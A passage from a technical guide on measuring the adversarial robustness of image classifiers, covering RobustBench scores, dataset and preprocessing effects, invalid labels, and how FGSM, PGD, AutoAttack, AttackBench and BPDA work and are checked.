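| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 78.6% | 59.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.66% |

ImageNet ranks above CIFAR-100 here despite having ten times as many classes, but Croce and colleagues, who run the leaderboard, allow attacks on ImageNet only half the budget. The rows aren't directly comparable, so a defence that scores 60% on ImageNet isn't necessarily weaker than one that scores 70% on CIFAR-10.

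*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, gives a higher top $\ell_\infty$ score on CIFAR-10, 75.28%. This is the accuracy under AutoAttack of a network with MeanSparse, an operation added after training that smooths out small variations in the network's internal signals. An attack that works around MeanSparse lowers the accuracy to 73.10%. RobustBench ranks models by their lowest known accuracy, so this one comes second.

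This entry adds MeanSparse to the network that leads the ranking. The addition raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points under AutoAttack alone, but under the stronger attack the modified network scores 0.6 points below the original. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists MeanSparse at 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the stronger attack, again just behind the network it modifies.

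*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports 76.4% accuracy on adversarial inputs for another modification of the leading CIFAR-10 network. Wang designed the attack procedure for the new method, so the figure doesn't belong in the same ranking. It should instead be compared with the 74.1% that the unmodified network scored under the same procedure. The modification also lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points.

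### Why some datasets are harder

The most obvious difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is the number of classes. In CIFAR-100, an attacker can aim for any of 99 wrong labels for each picture instead of nine, and some of them are similar to the right one. Wang points out that CIFAR-100 also has fewer images per class. Both sets have 60,000 images, so CIFAR-100 has 600 per class and CIFAR-10 has 6,000. Comparing the two datasets can't separate the effect of more classes from the effect of fewer images per class.

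More training data does help. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists these scores for networks of one large design, WideResNet-70-16:

| Additional training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.14% |
| 1 million synthetic | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic | 66.10% |
| 50 million synthetic, from a better image generator | 70.69% |

The networks come from four papers with different training methods, so the gains can't be attributed to the extra images alone. But the last two rows suggest that the quality of the images matters more than the quantity. This is consistent with earlier work reviewed in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), in which low-quality synthetic images limited the benefit of adding more.

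The extra images do not close the gap between the datasets. On CIFAR-100, according to RobustBench, the same design scores 30.03% with no additional data and 42.66% with 50 million synthetic images. That gain of 12.6 points is smaller than the 13.6 points gained on CIFAR-10, so the gap grew from 27 points to 28. Anyone comparing two defences should check what data each was trained on, since 50 million extra images can raise accuracy more than a new method does.

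The distance between classes limits the accuracy any defence can reach on adversarial inputs. Suppose a cat picture and a dog picture differ by at most 16 levels in every colour value. The picture halfway between them is within 8 levels of both, so an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can reach it from either one. Any label a classifier gives the halfway picture will be wrong for at least one of the two originals, so no defence can be right on both.

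Resolution matters because an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change every value at once. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with made-up data in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*. Each input is a list of $d$ random brightnesses between 0 and 1, and its label depends on whether the first is above one half. A perfect classifier exists, and the attacker can flip its prediction only when the first value is within $\varepsilon$ of one half. This is true of a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of inputs, or 6.3% at a budget of 8/255.

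Now rearrange the data so that the label depends on whether the average of all the values is above one half. A perfect classifier still exists, but the average of thousands of random values is nearly always very close to one half, and the attacker can push all of them in the same direction. The share of inputs that the attacker can flip is now at least

$$1-\frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}$$

This comes to 92% for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. It is over 99% for an ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels, even at half the budget. Clean accuracy is 100% throughout.

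The formula does not predict real scores, because photographs aren't random noise and a larger picture also shows its subject more clearly. Ding and colleagues also show that if inputs were uniformly random and fell into ten equally common classes, a classifier with perfect clean accuracy would be vulnerable to attack on at least 94% of them at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the best network keeps 84.97% accuracy at that budget. Ding and colleagues investigated class distance and several other explanations for the differences between real datasets, but reached no definitive answer.

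### Harmless changes that move the score

Ding and colleagues wanted to explain why Mądry and colleagues' networks did far better under attack on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. The difference was puzzling because ordinary networks' best clean accuracies on the two datasets are less than 3 points apart, and the attacker's budget was nearly ten times as large on MNIST (0.3 against 8/255).

Ding and colleagues suspected the pixel values. Most MNIST pixels are almost pure black or pure white, while CIFAR-10 values cover the whole range. So they made versions of each dataset that were more like the other, without changing what the pictures show. They softened the edges of the MNIST digits, and they pushed the CIFAR-10 values towards the extremes with this formula:

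$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,\frac{|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2}+\frac{1}{2}$$

Setting $p=2$ leaves the picture unchanged, and larger values increase the contrast. With $p=4$, for instance, brightnesses of 0.48 and 0.52 become 0.40 and 0.60. They were 10 levels apart and are now 51 levels apart, but the attacker may still move each by only 8. Brightnesses near black or near white move closer together, so the effect on a whole picture depends on its brightnesses.

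Ding and colleagues trained new networks on each version of the data and tested them on that same version. The clean accuracy of ordinary networks stayed similar, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks changed a great deal. In theory, a reversible transformation of the data doesn't affect the best possible clean accuracy, because a classifier could first undo it. Robust accuracy can still change, because the transformation alters the distances between pictures, and the attacker's budget is measured as a distance.

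Black-and-white digits are the extreme case. Ding and colleagues rounded every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1 and trained a network with a method that proves an upper limit on its error under attack. The network had 97.65% clean accuracy and a proven limit of 3.00%. On the original digits, the same method could only prove a limit of 37.70%. The rounded digits are easy to defend because every pixel starts as 0 or 1, so rounding the attacked picture removes any change smaller than 0.5. A defence can do very well on such data without being any use on photographs.

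Changes of this kind happen in practice. Ding and colleagues found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also depends on gamma correction, a routine adjustment of mid-tone brightness, and they infer that the robustness a network can achieve may depend on the lighting in which the pictures were taken. An evaluator should therefore test on images from the same cameras and image processing that the system will use. A published score from a differently processed copy of the data may be much too high or too low.

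### Test pictures from somewhere else

Ding and colleagues retrained their networks for each version of the data, but the owner of a deployed classifier usually can't retrain it every time the weather changes. Standard test images come from the same source as the training images, so a good score on them is weak evidence that the defence will work when conditions change.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *OODRobustBench* to measure how well robustness holds up on pictures from sources that differ from the training data. They attacked several hundred robust models on such pictures and found that robust accuracy dropped substantially, though models that did better on the standard test also tended to do better on these pictures. The standard score is therefore a reasonable guide to which of two defences is stronger, but it gives a poor estimate of how often either will fail in use.

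Adversarial training can make a classifier worse at handling a particular shift. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog and no attacker. An undefended network got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained ones got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an unusually bad case, and Croce and colleagues note that adversarial training helps on average over all the types of damage in the collection. Still, the owner of an outdoor camera would want to know about the fog result before choosing a defence. An attacker who also altered the foggy pictures could only lower these figures.

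### When the correct label is no longer correct

Robust accuracy relies on the assumption that no allowed change alters what a picture shows. The evaluator keeps the original label and marks every other answer wrong. If an attack changes a blurry picture of a cat into one that people would say shows a dog, the evaluator still marks "cat" right and "dog" wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues (2020) exploited this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. The usual attack makes a change that people ignore but the classifier doesn't. They looked for the opposite, a small change that makes people give a digit a new label while the classifier keeps the old one. They succeeded against adversarially trained networks and networks with proven robustness. The proofs were valid, but they guaranteed that the network would keep giving an answer that people now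 considered wrong. Tramèr and colleagues also found that defending against the usual attack made networks more vulnerable to theirs.

Rounding pixel values for digits has the same flaw. With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can fade a white digit to 0.6 and draw another digit on the black background at 0.4. A person would see both and might well hesitate. Rounding removes the second digit and restores the original before classification, and this counts as a success in the test.

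Invalid labels put a ceiling on the score. Let $q$ be the share of test pictures that some allowed change turns into another class in the eyes of people. A classifier that always agrees with people gives the new label on those altered pictures, and the test marks it wrong, so

$$\text{Worst} \le 1-q$$

A classifier can beat this limit only by ignoring changes that people can see, so a higher score near the limit may be a bad sign.

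For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ceiling on robust accuracy may be around 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), who trained the leading $\ell_\infty$ network, estimated it in two ways in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They fitted curves to the growth in robust accuracy with network size and with the amount and quality of the data, and the curves levelled off near 90%. They also showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated from the answers that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, because some of the pictures no longer matched their labels.

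On this estimate, the leading score of 73.71% is about 16 points below what is achievable, rather than the 26 points that separate it from 100%. The 90% figure is rough, because the curves extend far beyond any trained network and the human study was small. The study's pictures also came from attacks that aimed to fool a network. An attacker who tried to change what people see could probably make more of the labels wrong, which would lower the true ceiling.

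A tighter rule for the attacker would avoid some invalid labels. Each change must stay within the budget and also leave the picture closer to its original than to any other picture in the dataset (that is, inside the original's Voronoi cell). The attacker then can't turn one picture in the dataset into another of a different class, however large the budget. But a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training picture gets a perfect score on the training data under this rule, because no allowed change alters which picture is nearest. Closeness in pixel values also doesn't determine what people see, since a digit with another drawn faintly over it may still be closest to its original.

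### Whether CIFAR-10 is a good enough test

The paper *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues against using the CIFAR-10 ranking as a guide to practical robustness. It claims that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, so people can see them and even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. It also claims that results on 32 × 32 pixel images carry over poorly to larger images, where the changes are even easier to detect.

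The point about detection is weaker than it looks, because AutoAttack isn't designed to hide its changes, and attackers who do try to hide theirs have evaded many detectors. But the budget does seem to be near the most that such small images can be changed without becoming invalid, as Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images suggest. The point about resolution is harder to answer, and Ding and colleagues also warn that some datasets may not be representative enough for comparing defences.

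CIFAR-10 has the advantage of small pictures, which take little compute to attack, and it has by far the longest record. Bunzel counts 98 robust models in its $\ell_\infty$ ranking, against 30 for ImageNet. The ranking goes back to Mądry and colleagues' network, which now stands at 44.04%, so a reader can see how much defences have improved under fixed conditions. The leading score is still well short of 90%, which leaves room to separate good defences from better ones.

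The rankings on the two datasets also agree fairly well. Seven papers have $\ell_\infty$ entries for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in the tables that Croce and colleagues publish. If we compare these papers two at a time, using the best entry from each, the paper that ranks higher on CIFAR-10 also ranks higher on ImageNet in 19 of the 21 pairs. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because most of the papers used different networks for the two datasets. Later papers also tend to use larger networks and more data on both, which would produce some agreement whatever the merits of the defences.

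The sizes of the differences between defences carry over much less well from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. The defence in one of the seven papers scored 71.07% on CIFAR-10, 1.4 points above the 69.71% scored by the defence in another. On ImageNet the second defence led by 9.6 points, with 58.50% against 48.94%. Testing on CIFAR-10 takes little compute, so it is a sensible way to find out whether a new defence is worth pursuing, but a small lead on CIFAR-10 is not a reason to choose a defence for a system that handles full-size photographs.

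## Run the standard attacks and count the inputs that survive

Once the threat model and test images are fixed, the evaluator attacks every image. The standard attacks range from one gradient computation per image to several thousand passes through the network, and the faster attacks miss many adversarial examples that the slower ones find.

### A single step: FGSM

The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced earlier, which moves every pixel by the full budget in a single step.

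On a linear model, no allowed change does more damage than the one FGSM makes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, which is linear, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the digits when they were unaltered and 99% after FGSM changed them with a budget of 0.25.

A neural network is only roughly linear, so FGSM can overshoot. Suppose the budget is 8 levels out of 255 and, in the direction FGSM picks, the network makes a mistake only when the change is between 3 and 5 levels. FGSM tries only the full 8-level change, so it misses the mistake. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal.

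A good score under FGSM alone is therefore weak evidence. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget had no robustness to PGD. They also mention a paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any picture into the same plain grey, so no classifier could do better than guess at a budget of 0.5 or more.

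### Many steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which brings the image back within the budget. The attack runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
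2. Move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from another random point, and count the attack as successful if any run makes the classifier err.

Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, projection means clipping each pixel. With a budget of 8 levels, a pixel that starts at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, so a step to 109 ends at 108. A pixel that starts at 250 can rise only to 255, because the result must be a valid image. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the attack steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the total change whenever its length exceeds $\varepsilon$.

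In the overshooting example, PGD starts from the original image and moves in steps of 2 levels, reaching 2 levels and then 4, where the network misclassifies the image. The software has to save that image because a later step may leave the narrow region again. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) note in *AttackBench* that many implementations return only the last image, which isn't always the best one found.

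The evaluator has to choose the step size with care. Ten steps of half a level cover only 5 of the 8 levels, while very large steps bounce between the edges of the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, where the budget was 0.3. Their results on one adversarially trained network show how much the extra work finds:

| Attack on the MNIST network | Gradient computations per image | Accuracy |
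|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

FGSM lowered accuracy by 3.2 points and the longest PGD run lowered it by 9.5, so PGD found about three times as many adversarial examples. On the CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

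Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. This has held up well for their own networks and budgets. Later attacks, including one that uses no gradients, lowered the MNIST figure only to about 88% and the CIFAR-10 figure to about 44%. On many other defences, PGD missed most of the adversarial examples.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

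In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blamed PGD's failures on its fixed step size and its usual loss, and many poor evaluations on using too few kinds of attack. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and has no settings for the evaluator to tune.

| Attack | Effort per image | Weakness of PGD that it addresses |
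|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 steps | The step size is fixed |
| Targeted APGD with the DLR loss | 9 runs of 100 steps | The gradient of cross-entropy can vanish |
| Targeted FAB | 9 runs of 100 steps | Results depend on the step size and on the scale of the network's scores |
| Square Attack | Up to 5,000 queries | The search relies on gradients |

#### APGD: a step size that adapts

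Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step of twice the budget, so it can cross the whole allowed range at once, and it carries part of each move into the next. At set checkpoints it either halves the step or keeps it. In a run of 100 steps, Croce and Hein's formula puts the checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, which leaves plenty of time to explore before the search narrows.

APGD halves the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step if the last checkpoint left the step unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image found so far.

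Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. It lost mainly on defences where very large steps happened to work best because the gradients were misleading. But on average APGD reduced accuracy only slightly more, to 54.0%, compared with 54.8% for the version of PGD that most often did best.

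#### A loss that doesn't vanish

Changing the loss helped much more. To see why, it helps to know that a network first computes a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, for each label and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose an image's scores are 5 for the correct label and 3 and 1 for two others. The correct label has a probability of 87%. If the designer multiplies every score by 100, the order of the labels stays the same, so the classifier makes the same decisions. But the probability of the correct label now falls short of 1 by about $10^{-87}$, and the computer rounds the gradient of cross-entropy to zero at every pixel. In this form of gradient masking, PGD has no direction to move in, even though all the adversarial examples still exist.

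*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) reports that PGD with cross-entropy left a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues with 90.2% accuracy. After Croce and Hein divided the network's scores by a million, which does not change its decisions, PGD reduced accuracy to 12.9% with a step of a tenth of the budget and to 2.5% with a step of half the budget.

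For AutoAttack they designed a loss that stays the same under such rescaling, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

The loss is minus the difference between the correct label's score and the highest other score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct label scores 5 and the others score 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Scores of 500, 300 and 100 give the same loss. The loss is positive only when the classifier is wrong. APGD reduced the average accuracy of the same 43 networks to 48.5% with this loss and to 54.0% with cross-entropy.

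AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the loss. It aims in turn at each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores, and counts the image as fooled if any run succeeds. Croce and Hein compared the targeted and untargeted forms on 36 CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks. The targeted form was stronger on 35 of them, with a difference of 12 points for one defence.

#### FAB: the shortest way to the boundary

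The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier err, instead of the highest loss within a budget. It treats the boundary between the correct label $y$ and a rival label $l$ as flat near the current image. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the distance to that flat boundary is

$$d_l=\frac{|z_l-z_y|}{\|\nabla_x z_l-\nabla_x z_y\|_1}$$

The numerator is the gap between the two scores. The denominator is the sum of the rates at which the gap changes with each pixel. If the gap is 2 and the rate is 0.1 for each of 784 pixels, the boundary is 2/78.4 away, or about 0.026. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies both the gap and the rates by 100, so the distance stays the same.

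FAB moves the image slightly past the estimated boundary, with a pull towards the original to keep it close. Whenever the classifier errs, FAB records the image, moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and repeats from there. A short search along the line to the original then brings the best result closer to it. AutoAttack's targeted version considers one rival label per run, because finding every boundary takes a lot of computation when there are 1,000 classes.

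FAB has no step size to tune, and one run gives the accuracy at every budget, while PGD needs a separate run for each. On Pang and colleagues' network, FAB left an accuracy of 0.3% without any rescaling. In Croce and Hein's tests on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, averaged over five budgets, FAB and PGD left similar accuracies under the $\ell_\infty$ norm (45.5% and 46.1%), but FAB was much stronger under $\ell_1$ (29.5% against 49.5%). PGD did slightly better on larger images under $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$.

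FAB can also fail badly. Against a defence by Xiao and colleagues, it did not fool the network on any image, so accuracy stayed at the clean level of 79.3%, while Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.4%.

#### Square Attack: no gradients

Square Attack needs only the network's output scores. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes the $\ell_\infty$ version, which first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering the colours by the full budget. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position, sets a new random direction for each colour inside it, and keeps the result only if the correct label's lead shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

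This is much more efficient than drawing each random change from scratch, because each success builds on the earlier ones. With a budget of 0.05, the attack fooled an undefended ImageNet network on every test image it had classified correctly, using 73 queries on average. Changing scattered pixels instead of squares raised the average to 339. The designers argue that squares work well because the first layers of these networks combine neighbouring pixels, and a square fills more of those neighbourhoods than any other shape of the same area.

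Square Attack is most useful when a model's gradients are misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network with $\ell_2$ changes, which the network had not been trained to resist. At a budget of 2.0, PGD with 100 restarts left 59.8% accuracy, while a single run of Square Attack left 16.7%. On another MNIST defence, one run of PGD left 70.6%, PGD with 10,000 restarts left 5.0%, and Square Attack left 2.6%.

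### Count an image only if it survives every attack

Each attack leaves a different set of survivors, and robust accuracy counts only the images that every attack fails on. In the ten-image example, the classifier gets images 1 to 9 right, and attack A fools it on images 1 to 4. Suppose the evaluator adds attack B, which fools the classifier on images 4 to 7.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
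|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong |
| Attack A | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | wrong |
| Attack B | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Both | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong |

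Accuracy is 50% under attack A and 50% under attack B, but only two of the ten images, 8 and 9, survive both, so robust accuracy is 20%. Averaging the two accuracies or taking the lower one gives 50%, which is too high because a real attacker can try A on an image and then B if A fails.

The two separate scores don't determine the combined score. If B had fooled the classifier on the same four images as A, robust accuracy would have stayed at 50%. If B had fooled it on images 5 to 8, only image 9 would have survived, and robust accuracy would have been 10%. The evaluator therefore needs the result for each image, and readers can't work out the combined score from a paper that reports only one accuracy per attack.

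Attacking only the survivors saves time and leaves the final count the same. The evaluator runs A on images 1 to 9 and then B on images 5 to 9, where B succeeds on three. But B's success rate of 3 out of 5 shouldn't be compared with A's 4 out of 9, because B was run only on images that had survived A.

Croce and colleagues repeat a criticism of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, for reporting average performance over several attacks. With an average, adding a useless attack makes a defence look better.

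### How far published scores fell in 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks with published robust accuracies, mostly from recent conference papers, and measured a lower robust accuracy than the published one for 48 of them. The median drop was about 4 percentage points. For 13 networks the drop was more than 10 points, and for eight it was more than 30. The largest drop was on MNIST, where one defence's accuracy fell from a published 64.25% to zero.

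Their results for six CIFAR-10 defences, listed here by the researchers who proposed them, show which attacks lowered accuracy. The budget is 8/255 for every defence except that of Xiao and colleagues, where it is 0.031, which is almost the same.

| Defence | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 36.5% |
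| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% |
| Qin and colleagues | 52.8% | 55.7% | 52.9% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 52.8% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |

Published scores were a poor guide to choosing a defence. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, Zhang and Xu's had the highest published score, but under AutoAttack it was less robust than Mądry and colleagues' much older network, which scored 44.0%. Carmon and colleagues' network had the third-highest published score and was the most robust of the 25.

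APGD with cross-entropy left the top two above their published scores, so a better step size alone would not have shown that those scores were too high. Across all 49 networks, that attack gave a lower score than the published one for 21, targeted APGD with the DLR loss for 45, FAB for 39 and Square Attack for 17. Square Attack's 17 included all nine MNIST networks.

Combining the attacks lowered accuracy most on the defences that broke. Accuracy under the combined attacks was 2.2 points lower than under the best single attack for Wang and Zhang's defence and 1.9 points lower for Xiao and colleagues', but only 0.01 points lower for Carmon and colleagues'.

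The only published score that AutoAttack did not lower came from Qin and colleagues, who had tested their defence with a version of PGD that required far more computation, using 200 steps and 180 restarts. AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their figure. Small drops in other scores mean little, since some papers reported scores from only part of the test set.

AutoAttack also gave lower figures in all nine of its tests on randomised defences, by more than 10 points in seven of them. Croce and Hein had to adapt the attacks for these tests. They describe AutoAttack as a minimal test for a new defence, so an evaluation that uses nothing else meets only their lowest standard.

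### The same attack in different software

An attack's strength can depend on the library it comes from. AttackBench, which covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, measures that strength with a score called optimality.

For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest successful change from all the attacks they ran. These make up an imaginary best attack. They then draw two curves of accuracy against budget, one for the attack in question and one for the best attack, and compare the areas underneath:

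$$\text{Optimality}=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-\text{Area}_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-\text{Area}_{\text{best}}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the clean accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the best attack brings accuracy to zero. The product $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ is the area under the curve for an attack that never succeeds.

For example, if a classifier gets three images right and the smallest known harmful changes to them are 2, 4 and 10 levels, then $\varepsilon_0$ is 10. The area under the best attack's curve is the average of the three changes, 5.33. If another attack needs 3, 8 and 14 levels, its last result is beyond $\varepsilon_0$ and counts as 10, so its area is 7. Its optimality is (10 − 7)/(10 − 5.33), or 64%. An attack that matched the smallest known change on every image would score 100%, and one that found nothing within $\varepsilon_0$ would score 0%.

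This score is calculated for one network. Cinà and colleagues average it over five CIFAR-10 networks or four ImageNet ones, so that an attack can't rank first just by working well against a single defence. The score compares each attack with the best results found so far, so a new attack that finds smaller changes would lower the scores of existing attacks.

The PGD variant described earlier, which scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another, was APGD under the $\ell_1$ norm on CIFAR-10. The higher score came from its designers' code and the lower one from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). The gap was smaller under the more common $\ell_\infty$ norm, with 97.5% for the designers' code and 77.5% for ART. FGSM scored 62.9% under that norm.

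Cinà and colleagues traced the gap mainly to the default number of random starting points, which is five in the ART version and one in the original. AttackBench allows each attack 2,000 passes through the network per image, and it runs APGD repeatedly at different budgets to find the smallest that works. With five starts at every budget, the ART version used up its passes before it reached the small budgets. The difference might therefore be smaller in a test at a single budget with no limit on passes.

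The designers' own code isn't always the best choice either. On ImageNet under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the original APGD scored 39.1% and the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97%. The original used cross-entropy and AdvLib used the DLR loss, a difference that also mattered a lot in Croce and Hein's tests. Writing only "we ran APGD" leaves out the library, the loss and the number of restarts, any of which can change the result.

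The ranking supports two of the ideas behind AutoAttack. One is to avoid a fixed step size, which none of the attacks that ranked first uses. The other is to combine attacks. All 102 implementations fell short of 100%, so even the best missed smaller changes that others found. Cinà and colleagues, among others, take this as a reason to combine them.

### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench began as a leaderboard for AutoAttack, and its maintainers no longer update the older leaderboard. RobustBench's stated goal is to separate real progress from overestimated robustness in a field with thousands of papers.

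To enter a defence, its designers must have a public paper and share the trained network with the organisers, Croce and colleagues, who then run the evaluation. The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that survived the earlier ones. Designers may list a result temporarily without sharing the network, but the leaderboard marks it as unverified, and the organisers may remove it later. The code is public, so anyone can run the same test on their own classifier with a few lines of Python.

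The organisers exclude three kinds of defence, because each tends to make the standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust:

- Classifiers whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, for instance because they round the input to a few values. APGD and FAB then have nothing to follow. Attacks without gradients still work, but usually less well.
- Classifiers with a random component. Their gradients are noisy, and they may label the same image differently from one run to the next, so even the definition of robust accuracy has to change.
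- Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each input, such as a purifier that searches for the closest natural-looking picture. Computing gradients through the search is very difficult or very expensive.

Evaluators can attack defences of all three kinds with methods built for each defence, but Croce and colleagues know of no standard procedure that works reliably across them. They accept that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard and say they will lift them if such a procedure appears. Until then, readers can't infer how robust a defence is from its absence from RobustBench.

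### Defences that fit the test

Any fixed public test encourages people to design for it. Suppose a team tries twenty versions of a defence and publishes the one with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack. Some versions score well because they are robust, and others because they happen to confuse one or more of the four attacks. Picking the highest score favours both kinds, so the published figure may be too high even if nobody meant to cheat.

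RobustBench has several safeguards against this. The organisers invite outsiders to attack the listed defences with other methods, and when someone finds a lower accuracy, they rank the defence by that figure, as they did with MeanSparse. They also say they will replace AutoAttack if another standard attack consistently beats it using a similar amount of computation.

AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (20 images on the CIFAR-10 test set) after the gradient attacks have run. Square Attack has less information than the gradient attacks, so it should rarely succeed where they fail. Xiao and colleagues' defence, which had a published accuracy of 52.4%, prompted the warning. Its accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one.

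A defence that stops both Square Attack and the gradient attacks would get a high score without triggering the warning. Only an attack designed for that defence would reveal any remaining weakness, and such attacks depend on volunteers, who may not come forward. An earlier project, RobustML, relied entirely on outsiders to submit attacks, and Croce and colleagues say it received too few to give a full picture of the field.

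Attacks can become fitted to a benchmark too. Researchers have tested new attacks so often on the same two networks, TRADES and one by Mądry and colleagues, that the best and second-best attacks on Mądry's network differed by only 0.03 points on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in 2021. A new attack that looks no better than the old ones on those networks may still find far more adversarial examples on a less familiar defence. Croce and colleagues therefore published a collection of more than 80 defended networks for testing attacks.

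## Check that the attack worked

High robust accuracy may only mean that the attack broke down, so the evaluator has to check the attack as well as the defence.

The best-known reason an attack breaks down is gradient masking, which leaves it without a useful gradient to follow. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences whose design inevitably causes gradient masking. They called the effect obfuscated gradients, described three forms and found a way around each.

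### Shattered gradients

A gradient is shattered when it doesn't exist or is wrong, often because the defence contains a step whose output jumps. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Numerical problems can have the same effect, as in the network whose scores were so large that its gradient rounded to zero.

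The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the picture forwards through the real defence, jumps included, and swaps the troublesome step for a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. A purifier $g$ returns a picture close to the one it received, so the simplest approximation is to pretend that it changes nothing:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),y\big)\ \approx\ \nabla_u L\big(f(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

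The right-hand side is the gradient of the undefended classifier at the cleaned picture. This gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack, but it still leads to an adversarial example. The real defence has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in the forward pass as well as the backward pass, the attack was many times weaker against thermometer encoding and useless against a purifier called PixelDefend.

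### Random gradients

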